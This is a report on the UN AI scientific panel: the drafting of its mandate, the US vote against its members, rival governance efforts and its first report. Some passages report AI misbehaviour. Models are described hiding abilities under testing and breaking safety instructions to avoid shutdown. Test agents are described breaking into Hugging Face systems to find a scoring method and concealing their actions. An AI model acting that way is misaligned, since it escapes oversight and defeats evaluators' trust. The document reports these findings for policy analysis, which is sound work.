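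### The silence procedure of July

On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated Revision 4 as the "final draft" under a silence procedure, which gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. At least one apparently did, because the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025) includes a fifth revision dated 1 August. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August.

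The co-facilitators' drafts do not identify the objectors, but the changes between Revision 4 and the adopted text suggest what the objections were. The published Revision 4 dropped the requirement that the Secretary-General consider governments' nominations, and replaced the limit of two members per nationality with a limit of two per affiliation. A country with many universities and companies could have taken a large share of the seats under that rule. The adopted text has both limits and restores "due consideration to nominations from Member States", without the "other nominations" that earlier drafts had mentioned alongside them. Developing countries had wanted more influence over nominations, so these changes were probably a response to complaints from their side.

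The other large change went the opposite way and dropped a declaration that governments would have negotiated. Revision 4 had proposed the declaration in place of a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, a plan that CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes as contentious. In the adopted text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead hold consultations to agree on "common understandings", which may feed into the review of the Compact. CADE considers this the most significant difference from Revision 4. The United States objected even to this weaker version, telling the Assembly that such understandings were unnecessary. The August text therefore looks like a trade in which governments gained influence over nominations and those wary of global rules avoided a negotiated declaration.

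| Text | Members and who chooses them | Link to governments | UN support | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Independent experts; a selection committee oversees open nominations | None | Secretariat within the UN, working with agencies | Panel gives early warnings about new technologies |
| Zero draft, 19 March | 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General; 40 advisers elected by the General Assembly | Assembly elects the advisers | Digital office, ITU and UNESCO | Candidates disclose interests when nominated |
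| Revision 1, 15 May | 40 experts chosen by a committee of 20, half of it elected by governments | Plenary on AI, twice a year | Same three bodies | Assembly to adopt a declaration on AI governance |
| Revision 2, 4 June | 40 experts on the Secretary-General's closed list, appointed by the Assembly | One interactive dialogue a year | No body named; existing resources only | "Non-prescriptive" report; disclosure encouraged |
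| Revision 3, 24 June | As before, but the list is no longer "closed"; at most two per nationality | Up to two dialogues a year | Inter-Agency Working Group on AI added | Non-military AI only; disclosure required; Assembly resolution on AI governance planned |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Governments' nominations no longer mentioned; at most two per affiliation | Up to two dialogues a year, with the co-chairs | As in Revision 3 | Negotiated declaration replaces the planned resolution |
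| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | Governments' nominations restored; at most two per nationality or affiliation | As in Revision 4 | As in Revision 3 | "Common understandings" replace the declaration |

### The final terms

Under resolution 79/325, the panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints. He must look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and of women and men, and must consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. The zero draft had allowed members a second term and staggered the first appointments so that they would not all leave together, but the resolution omits both provisions.

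The panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" a year, and may add short briefs on particular themes. The outline and the zero draft had also listed AI's capabilities, but Revision 1 omitted them and no later draft restored them. This probably matters little, since the experts can hardly assess risks without discussing what the systems can do.

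The members elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs, and one of the co-chairs must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. They may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs meet the General Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", and the panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, first in Geneva in 2026 and then in New York in 2027.

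When the Assembly reviews the Compact at the session that begins in September 2027, it may decide whether the terms of the panel and the Dialogue should continue. Earlier drafts had said that both "shall be reviewed" then. In March, the Group of 77 had opposed a review because it wanted the two bodies to last. The new wording is not clearly better for the group, because although a review is no longer compulsory, the text now raises the question of whether the panel should continue at all.

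### Adoption without a vote

According to the United Nations record, the President of the General Assembly submitted the final draft on 18 August. No state sponsored it, so claims that the United States did are mistaken. The Assembly adopted the text on 26 August, and the United Nations lists it as "adopted without vote".

Rahimi-Midani overstates the agreement in writing that all 193 member states had reached consensus. Argentina immediately dissociated itself from the resolution, meaning that it had let the text pass but did not accept it. It had done the same with the Pact for the Future. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) presents the consensus as a sign of broad support, but Spain had led the talks and could be expected to see it that way. An automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), contains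 the speeches that followed, which suggest that most delegations had settled for less than they wanted.

Denmark, speaking for the EU, said that the talks had been "tougher than expected" and that the bloc was not entirely satisfied, although it had secured its main aim of scientific independence. Britain said it understood the nationality limit only as a way to balance regions, which reserved no seats for any country and gave no government a role in designating members.

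Iran said nearly the opposite, insisting that member states must keep firm authority over the selection. It regretted the loss of the plenary, a stronger role in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years, and the fellowships. These had been priorities of the whole Group of 77, and Iran said the co-facilitators had "largely disregarded" them. The Group of 77 (2025) was milder in its own statement, saying that it had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities, above all capacity building, and that it was pleased to join the consensus.

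China supported the group's statement and had negotiated under the same joint name. On its own behalf, it welcomed a leading role for the UN in AI governance and promoted its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. China lost less than most of the group by giving up a plenary, since a country with so many AI researchers could expect to have members on any expert panel.

The United States thanked Costa Rica and Spain for steering the text to consensus but rejected attempts by global bodies to exert "undue influence" over AI governance. It described the panel as a "non-binding international independent scientific process". It dissociated itself from the references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, but not from the panel. The United States could tolerate an independent panel more easily than an intergovernmental one because the experts'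 reports would not carry American approval.

The United States could have demanded a vote on the AI panel. It did so later in the same meeting on a resolution about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. The United States cast the only vote against that resolution, which passed by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. So it was willing to oppose a resolution alone that morning, but not the one on the AI panel.

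## The appointment vote and the positions of the major powers, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 the United States let the General Assembly create the UN AI Panel without a vote. But when the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the panel's 40 members, the United States requested a recorded vote and voted against the whole list. Only Paraguay joined it. The panel still held its first meeting less than three weeks later, but the country that is home to most of the leading AI developers now formally opposed it.

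### Choosing 40 people from 2,600 candidates

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, issued an open call for candidates in October 2025 and announced his recommendations on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Three UN bodies, the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before he chose about one in 65. Guterres called their work an "independent review" in a statement the UN published as *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*.

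The review of candidates was less independent than described. The digital office belongs to the UN Secretariat, which Guterres heads, and the ITU and UNESCO have their own AI mandates to protect. The zero draft of March 2025 had named the same three bodies to support the panel, but the co-facilitators deleted the names in June. The three then helped choose the panel's members. In his statement, Guterres did not explain how they had ranked the candidates or how closely he had followed their advice.

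IISD lists members from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States each have two, the most that the resolution allows for one nationality. Ten members come from EU countries, eight from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. Africa has twice as many UN member states as the EU, so it would have had twice as many votes in the plenary that the Group of 77 wanted, but it has fewer members than the EU on the expert panel. Africa is still better represented there than on the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, to which only three African countries nominate experts.

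Most of the 40 members specialise in AI, but the panel also includes Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, and Sonia Livingstone, a London School of Economics professor who advises on media literacy and rights online. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the members' backgrounds include government, business, universities and civil society. Both Americans are academics, according to AP. Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota works on data mining and high-performance computing, and Martha Palmer is a linguist who has retired from the University of Colorado. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, dean of an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

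### 117 votes to 2

The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). AP reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia, China and many developing countries. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members have no recorded position.

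Such gaps are common. In the August 2025 vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, 59 states had no recorded position, and in the vote on the 2026 HIV/AIDS meeting, 43 had none. Some of the 72 may have been unable to vote, because the UN Charter suspends the vote of a member that owes two years' contributions or more. Others may have stayed away to avoid choosing between the United States and the panel. The record does not show how many had either reason, so it would be wrong to count the 72 as silent supporters or opponents.

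Dozens of developing countries did not vote for the list, although the spokesperson for their own bloc, the Group of 77, had endorsed it just before the vote. The group has 134 members, but the list received only 117 votes in favour, including those of much of Europe. The UN's account of the meeting includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia, which both belong to the group.

The vote shows that the United States could not persuade even its closest allies to oppose the panel. It is weaker evidence that governments will use the panel's work, because they were voting on a list of people, which a government could approve without giving anything up or reading any of the panel's reports.

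### The American objections

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US Mission, told the Assembly that the panel and the Global Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, not on technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition between states. She presented this as a matter of sovereignty and, according to AP, added that AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate".

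The argument about the mandate applies more to the Dialogue, where governments discuss policy, than to the panel. Under resolution 79/325 the panel can only summarise research, in a report that must be "non-prescriptive", and the United States had described the panel in August as non-binding. The Assembly had also already created a scientific body on a strategic technology in 1955, the radiation committee, with the United States as a member. But findings can lead to talks on binding rules, as the IPCC's first report did, so a government that wants no global rules on AI has some reason to object before the first report appears.

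Lovelace also said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and accused such regimes of wanting to impose "controlled surveillance societies". The panel's design limits such influence, because no government approves the text and Chinese and Russian nationals hold only three of the 40 seats. Members serve in a personal capacity, although this protects scientists less if their government controls their employer. The objection would have been much stronger against the panel the Group of 77 and China asked for, in which Chinese delegates would have sat in the plenary. The United States had itself promoted government membership for the climate panel in the 1980s.

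Her complaint that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way" had more substance. The resolution required an open call with published criteria, and the UN named the reviewers. But Guterres gave no reasons in his statement for preferring these 40 people to more than 2,500 others, and the Assembly had eight days between the announcement and the vote.

### The replies

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that the United States had called a vote. In its full statement, the Group of 77 also invoked national sovereignty, as a principle that international frameworks on AI should uphold. The United States treated sovereignty as a reason to keep the UN out of AI, while the developing countries treated it as a reason to have a UN panel, because many of them cannot assess the technology themselves and would otherwise depend on what foreign companies and governments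 told them.

The group's expectations also help to explain American suspicion. It wanted impartial advice "aimed at ensuring fair, equitable, enabling, and inclusive access to AI", and assessments of AI governance as well as of risks and opportunities. It listed technology transfer and affordable finance among its priorities for international cooperation. The panel would be within its mandate if it assessed research on unequal access, but if it set out to secure access, it would be pursuing a political goal, even if most governments shared that goal.

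Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, called the members' independence essential to the panel's legitimacy. Britain supported the panel but wanted it to fill gaps that governments had left in the resolution. Its delegate urged the members to agree among themselves how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

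China asked the panel to make capacity building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Iran said that developing countries must be heard. Mexico came closest to answering Lovelace on the selection, praising its diligence and the balance of disciplines and regions. The Group of 77 was more careful. It repeated that the process should be transparent, inclusive and based on merit, but singled out for credit only Guterres's effort to represent every region.

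Ukraine's objection differed from that of the United States. Ukraine supported the panel and had joined the statement by Cyprus, but it abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian expert on AI regulation and ethics whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's delegate said that, on the information available, Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised a potential conflict of interest.

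The Assembly was voting on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose Neznamov without opposing the other 39. Its abstention should not count as support for the American position. The case also exposed a weakness in the resolution, which requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest but does not specify who should judge them. An employer's ties to a government are harder to judge than shares in an AI company, because many scientists work for state-funded universities or institutes.

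### Why the list met a vote when the resolution had not

Most of what Lovelace objected to had been in the resolution that the United States let pass in August. One difference was that governments had negotiated the resolution but not the list of members. The American delegate could also dissociate from passages in the resolution while letting the rest stand, whereas the Assembly had to accept or reject the list as a whole. Lovelace objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which suggests that the choice of members mattered.

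The United States had also hardened its policy in the weeks before the vote, when it ordered its withdrawal from the climate and biodiversity panels and refused to back the International AI Safety Report. This shift is probably the main cause, although the evidence is mostly the timing.

The United States still took part in other UN appointments. At the same February meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the Joint Inspection Unit, which inspects the UN's own management, and nobody asked for a vote. The Americans could not have expected to defeat the list. But because they voted against it on the record, they will not have to explain later why they are ignoring the panel's reports, as they would if they had joined the consensus.

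### American partnerships and voluntary commitments

The American alternative consists of voluntary commitments by the companies and partnerships with countries that want fast growth in AI. The main partnership is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. At its second summit, in June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg rejected a global governance framework and offered "innovation sovereignty" instead, as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. He meant that a country should seek the ability to contribute to new breakthroughs rather than try to build every part of the supply chain at home.

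*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement at the summit in favour of growth. Ten new partners joined Pax Silica, including the EU, Costa Rica and El Salvador. Costa Rica and Spain had led the negotiations on the UN AI Panel, and El Salvador was co-chairing the Global Dialogue. These governments evidently saw no need to choose between an American partnership on supply chains and a UN panel on science.

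In the United States, an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the accord also covers protection against AI systems gaining unintended access to computers, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

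Independent audits could reveal more about a company than a science panel can learn from published research. But an auditor examines one company at a time, and other countries will learn from the results only if someone publishes them.

At the UN on 22 September, Trump restated his opposition to global rules, rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Earlier that month, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. G20 innovation ministers then called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while leaving room for international discussions. The other ministers could agree to this wording without abandoning the panel, because it is compatible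 with an independent panel that has no regulatory powers.

Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argues that Trump's position contrasts even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. That is fair on safety and on the UN, but the 34 countries that signed the June statement show that many governments share the American emphasis on growth. The administration has also not refused all talks on risk. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI around the time of Xi's visit to the United States in September. Bilateral talks give the United States a say in the outcome, which it would not have in an independent panel's report.

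### China's organisation in Shanghai

China voted for the panel and, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN. It has asked that the panel put capacity building first, which is what most governments want. The Dialogue's organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before it met in Geneva in July. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

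The UN resolution provided no money for capacity building, and China has been building an organisation that could offer some. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed a treaty on 16 July 2026 to establish it in Shanghai. The Chinese state agency Xinhua lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and quotes Xi Jinping as calling the organisation an answer to the call of the Global South.

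Most of the Global South has not signed so far. The organisation has fewer than a quarter as many founding members as the Group of 77 has countries. Kazakhstan also joined the American partnership. Tanner and colleagues see the organisation as a sign of China's ambition to build an alternative structure for AI governance. Guterres does not treat it as a rival, at least in public. In Shanghai the day after the signing, he called it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had launched in 2023.

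The organisation's declared purpose, to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, is much broader than reviewing research, so it need not duplicate the panel's work. It could still weaken the panel's influence in developing countries. If the organisation provides training, equipment and advice from Shanghai, which the panel cannot do, ministries with few AI staff may spend more time working with it and less time reading the panel's assessments. China would also have far more influence over the organisation, which it founded and hosts, than over the panel, where two of the 40 experts are Chinese.

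### Britain's Manchester Compact and the EU's support

Britain wants an agreement among governments on safety. It takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
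- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham also offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

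The announcement gives the UN AI Panel no role. Britain is again working through a smaller group of countries, as it did when it commissioned the International AI Safety Report. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Britain as presenting itself as an honest broker. The G20 is attractive because both the United States and China are members. However, it works by consensus, and the United States has already asked its members not to build new oversight bodies. The compact could use the panel's findings as common ground, but a government that voted against appointing the panel's members may prefer another source.

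The EU has given the panel the strongest public support. At the Geneva Dialogue, Roberto Viola of the European Commission said that political debate on AI was moving faster than the evidence, and that the panel would supply a "factual baseline" for decisions. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he also called it critical that the panel work free of external pressure. However, he said that only peer-reviewed and internationally validated evidence gives policy a solid basis, a standard that an annual report on AI will struggle to meet.

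### The cost of American opposition

When the United States leaves the IPCC, its seat in the plenary is empty and it stops paying its contribution. The UN AI Panel has no government seats, and its two American members stay in office until February 2029. The panel therefore loses mainly the help that a willing American government could have added.

Evidence would have been the most valuable US contribution. Tanner and colleagues cite the panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. American officials can also see models before the public does. Besides the June scheme, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A cooperative administration could have given the panel summaries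 of such tests with the commercial secrets removed. Guterres asked for something similar in September, when he said the countries leading in AI must share information on emerging safety risks.

A friendlier US administration might not have shared much information either. The interim International AI Safety Report had to rely on published sources even though the United States took part. The UN AI Panel can use the same published research, and the British institute also tests advanced models. Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies, which raises questions about independence but brings some industry knowledge. The shortage of evidence will be worst for the abilities of unreleased models. It should matter less for AI's effects on work, schools or elections, which researchers can study wherever people use AI.

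The direct financial loss is tiny. The UN expected the resolution to cost between $60,000 and $100,000 a year, excluding travel. The United States owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, so its share would be between $13,000 and $22,000. Other donors could easily cover that, and Spain offered at the February meeting to host the panel's first in-person meeting. A general cash shortage at the UN is more dangerous because the panel depends on UN staff. If the United States pays late or withholds part of what it owes, the panel will be harmed along with bodies the United States does not object to.

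The largest loss is probably that US federal officials, who have the most direct authority over the leading developers, have little reason to use the findings of a panel that their government rejected. They also need the panel less than most. Guterres argued that it would let all states discuss AI on an equal footing "regardless of their technological capacity", and the United States already has the strongest capacity. The findings may still affect American companies indirectly, because the EU's AI Act applies to models that they offer in Europe. If European regulators use the panel's assessments to judge what counts as good risk management, those companies will have to take them into account.

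Most other governments have stayed involved. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers in Geneva, where the panel presented its preliminary report. Even the United States took part, although it sent no minister, only a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Attendance is a modest sign of recognition, as the IPCC's early plenaries showed, but 163 delegations is well above the 117 votes in February.

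The United States cannot block the panel's reports, but the Dialogue's future is less secure. At a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants pointed out that the panel has a three-year term, while the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in 2027. If governments do not renew that mandate, the panel will keep its members but lose the main meeting at which ministers hear its findings.

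## The UN AI Panel at work and the tests of its credibility, March to December 2026

The UN AI Panel met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. Governments had given the panel's members a deadline but almost no rules, so the members worked out their procedures while writing the report. Many governments have praised the panel, but there is little sign yet that they use its findings. Critics have focused on its independence, which outsiders cannot easily check because the panel has published little about its members' interests, its donors' terms or its methods.

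### Four months to a first report

The members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs at their first meeting, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The panel met in person only once before the report came out, for three days in Madrid in April. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of a General Assembly session on 19 June, has the fullest account of how the panel worked. Bengio told delegates that the Madrid meeting had been crucial for agreeing on the report's structure and scope, with less than three months left.

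The members divided the subject among seven working groups: the science of AI; its uses in other sciences, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and the management and reliability of AI systems. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the whole panel, but had no extra say over the text. Any member could read another group's drafts and sit in on its meetings.

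After Madrid, an editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group made the urgent decisions about the text. Most members had two or three meetings a week. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says it held more than 60 online meetings before its report came out.

Ressa said at the launch that the members had written the report in about a month and a half and that its figures ran to May, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. The panel therefore called the report preliminary, and Bengio described the next one, due in 2027, as the first annual report.

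### Who drafts the text and who can object

Any member can challenge a sentence or add evidence. In Madrid the members discussed what to do if one member's objection to a conclusion stalled the whole report. They agreed that each member would read the finished text and either sign off on it or refuse. The report would record any refusal at the end, but nobody refused. This rule prevents a single member from vetoing a finding, which a determined government can do at an IPCC approval session.

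It is less clear how much agreement a finding needs. Ressa described the report's contents as the minimum that all 40 members agreed on, while Bengio described them as points that a sufficient majority agreed on. Bengio's standard might let in a claim that as many as 19 members doubted, whereas under Ressa's a single doubter could keep it out. The report's disclaimer is closer to Bengio's version, since the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably "unilateral" should be "unanimous") and say that nobody has to endorse every point.

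Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel published a smooth consensus even though its job includes documenting disagreement. They have a good case, because forty people from physics, law, medicine and journalism must have disagreed about something that governments would want to know. The interim International AI Safety Report printed Ciarán Seoighe's objection to its tone without losing any authority. The UN panel also allows members to dissent, but only as a last resort when they cannot accept the text, so ordinary scientific disagreements disappear during drafting.

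Three editors from the United Nations University also worked on the report, taking instructions from the panel on content and from the university on administration. Nine officials from other UN bodies served as rapporteurs, including two from the human rights office, which civil society groups had tried and failed to get included in the resolution. Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, says that several members of its community contributed. The report's credits do not mention Mila, though some of these contributors may be panel members.

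In June, Britain asked whether the panel would publish its methodology and how it divided the drafting between members and others. Ressa replied that drafting was collective, but neither co-chair said whether the methodology would be published. Tucker and colleagues, writing a week after the launch, found no clear account of how the panel weighs evidence, ranks subjects or makes decisions when members disagree. Outsiders know about its rules mostly from speeches.

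### What the panel concluded, and how firmly

The panel's main conclusion is that AI is gaining capabilities faster than anyone can measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. But test scores are becoming harder to interpret. A model may have memorised the answers. It may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so a low score on a test of dangerous abilities may mean either that the model lacks them or that it is hiding them.

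The panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which act towards goals with little supervision, will follow their instructions. It wrote that the gap between capabilities and ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but did not estimate how likely such outcomes are.

On benefits, the panel cited AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and has over three million users in research. But it argued that access to AI does little good by itself. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the screening saved patients' sight because an existing network of clinics could treat those identified.

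| Finding | Evidence the panel gives | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities are growing quickly | Best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026 | Strong for test results, weaker for everyday work |
| Nobody can guarantee control of AI agents | In laboratories, AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down | Shows that this can happen, but not how often it would in ordinary use |
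| Two countries dominate development | In 2025 the United States produced 59 notable models, China 35 and all other countries 13 | Strong, though it depends on which models count as notable |
| AI's effect on jobs depends on a country's institutions | Employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by about 15% relative to others; Danish data show almost no effect | Weak, because the two studies may differ in whom they counted |

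The panel worded some findings more firmly than others, but unlike the IPCC, it did not use a fixed confidence scale, which Tucker and colleagues recommend. Without one, a minister cannot easily tell that the figures on concentration are much better supported than the explanation of the job losses.

Ressa told the Assembly that governments were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because agreement among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre. This is plausible for individual sentences but less convincing for the whole report, because the choice of subjects also affects how alarming it is. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel gave more space to catastrophic risk and the most advanced systems than to the harms and inequalities that existing AI causes, and that this matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. India told the June session that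 risks should not become the panel's only focus and that developing countries needed equal attention to the benefits.

The panel says it aimed for balance, and two of its seven groups dealt mainly with people's rights and well-being. But it has not explained how it ranked its subjects, so it has not fully answered either complaint.

Some gaps come from the mandate. The panel left out military AI, as the resolution requires, and also the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it overlaps with the military domain. A government that reads only this report will get an incomplete picture of some of the most serious risks.

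### Signs of haste

Oweke's warning that a yearly cycle leaves little time to review drafts fits the first report well. The panel's description of its process mentions no outside reviewers, and Bengio said only that the panel might later set up a way to consult outside experts. The report's list of 386 references repeats several works, including a paper on machine translation in healthcare that appears three times. The panel also reports that AI tools brought gains in education where teachers were well prepared, but its source is a 2017 paper on One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave computers to schoolchildren.

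Mistakes like these do not affect the main conclusions, which have better support, but an outside reader would probably have caught them. The IPCC's error about the Himalayan glaciers shows how much damage one poorly sourced sentence can do when critics are looking for mistakes.

The panel defends publishing a preliminary text by arguing that waiting has drawbacks in this field. It cites a study which found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times as long between annual reports. The panel wrote in July that agents would "soon" complete work that takes programmers days or weeks. By December, agents often completed tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

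This is a good reason to report every year, but not to skip outside review. The International AI Safety Report also comes out about once a year, and its drafts go to outside specialists, companies and civil society. The panel has time to do the same in the ten months between the Geneva Dialogue and the next one.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also been slow to reach readers in some languages. The web page for its *Preliminary Report* offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. Officials who work in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish can read the conclusions but not most of the evidence.

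### The brief on OpenAI and Hugging Face

The panel's first thematic brief covered an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for the test's scoring method, not its answers. The panel released its brief on 21 September, as world leaders were gathering at the UN.

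In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release on the brief, Bengio says researchers have long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal nobody intended, could pursue it, and worked where nothing stopped it. Researchers had mostly studied such behaviour in laboratories. Bengio says that in this case all three conditions came together in a real system.

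The brief offers two explanations for the incident. The first is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, a problem that better security could fix. The second, which the panel considers graver, is that the way developers now train agents can produce ones that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, safeguards that work today may fail against later agents that understand and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about one as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

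The press release is less careful in places. It says "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a sweeping conclusion to draw from one incident, even with the wider research the panel reviewed. Qinghua Lu, a panel member who works on AI engineering, was more measured. Lu pointed out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage high risks through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, and that people could adapt these methods to AI.

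The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", so Oweke's concern that briefs receive less scrutiny than annual reports applies here too. But governments got an assessment about two months after the event, which was a practical answer to the EU's question in June about how the panel would respond to developments between its annual reports. A panel with a plenary could hardly have moved so fast, and its American delegates might have objected to a text about an American company's failings.

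### Members who work for technology companies

Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. Oweke adds that some of these companies are accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. A member in that position might hesitate to support a damaging finding even if no manager mentioned it. Four people cannot outvote 36, but they could have more influence in a working group, which would have only about six members if each person joined just one group.

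Pakistan and the EU both raised industry ties in June. Ressa replied that members continually disclose conflicts of interest, that confidentiality arrangements apply, and that the panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents. As UN "experts on mission", members have also each promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

These safeguards are sensible, but outsiders have to take them on trust. The panel's FAQ says members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. It does not say who reads the disclosures or when a member must stay out of a discussion. Ressa said members raise concerns about undue influence openly among themselves, which suggests that the panel largely polices itself.

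Tucker and colleagues compare how other bodies handle experts' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Confidentiality is therefore not unusual, but the UN panel has not shown that it has anything like the IPCC's committee. The panel is still young, however, and the IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy only after the crisis of 2010.

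The article by Tucker and colleagues included the kind of disclosure they want from the panel: Dignum had sat on the UN Advisory Body that proposed the panel, and the website that published the article had received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's donors.

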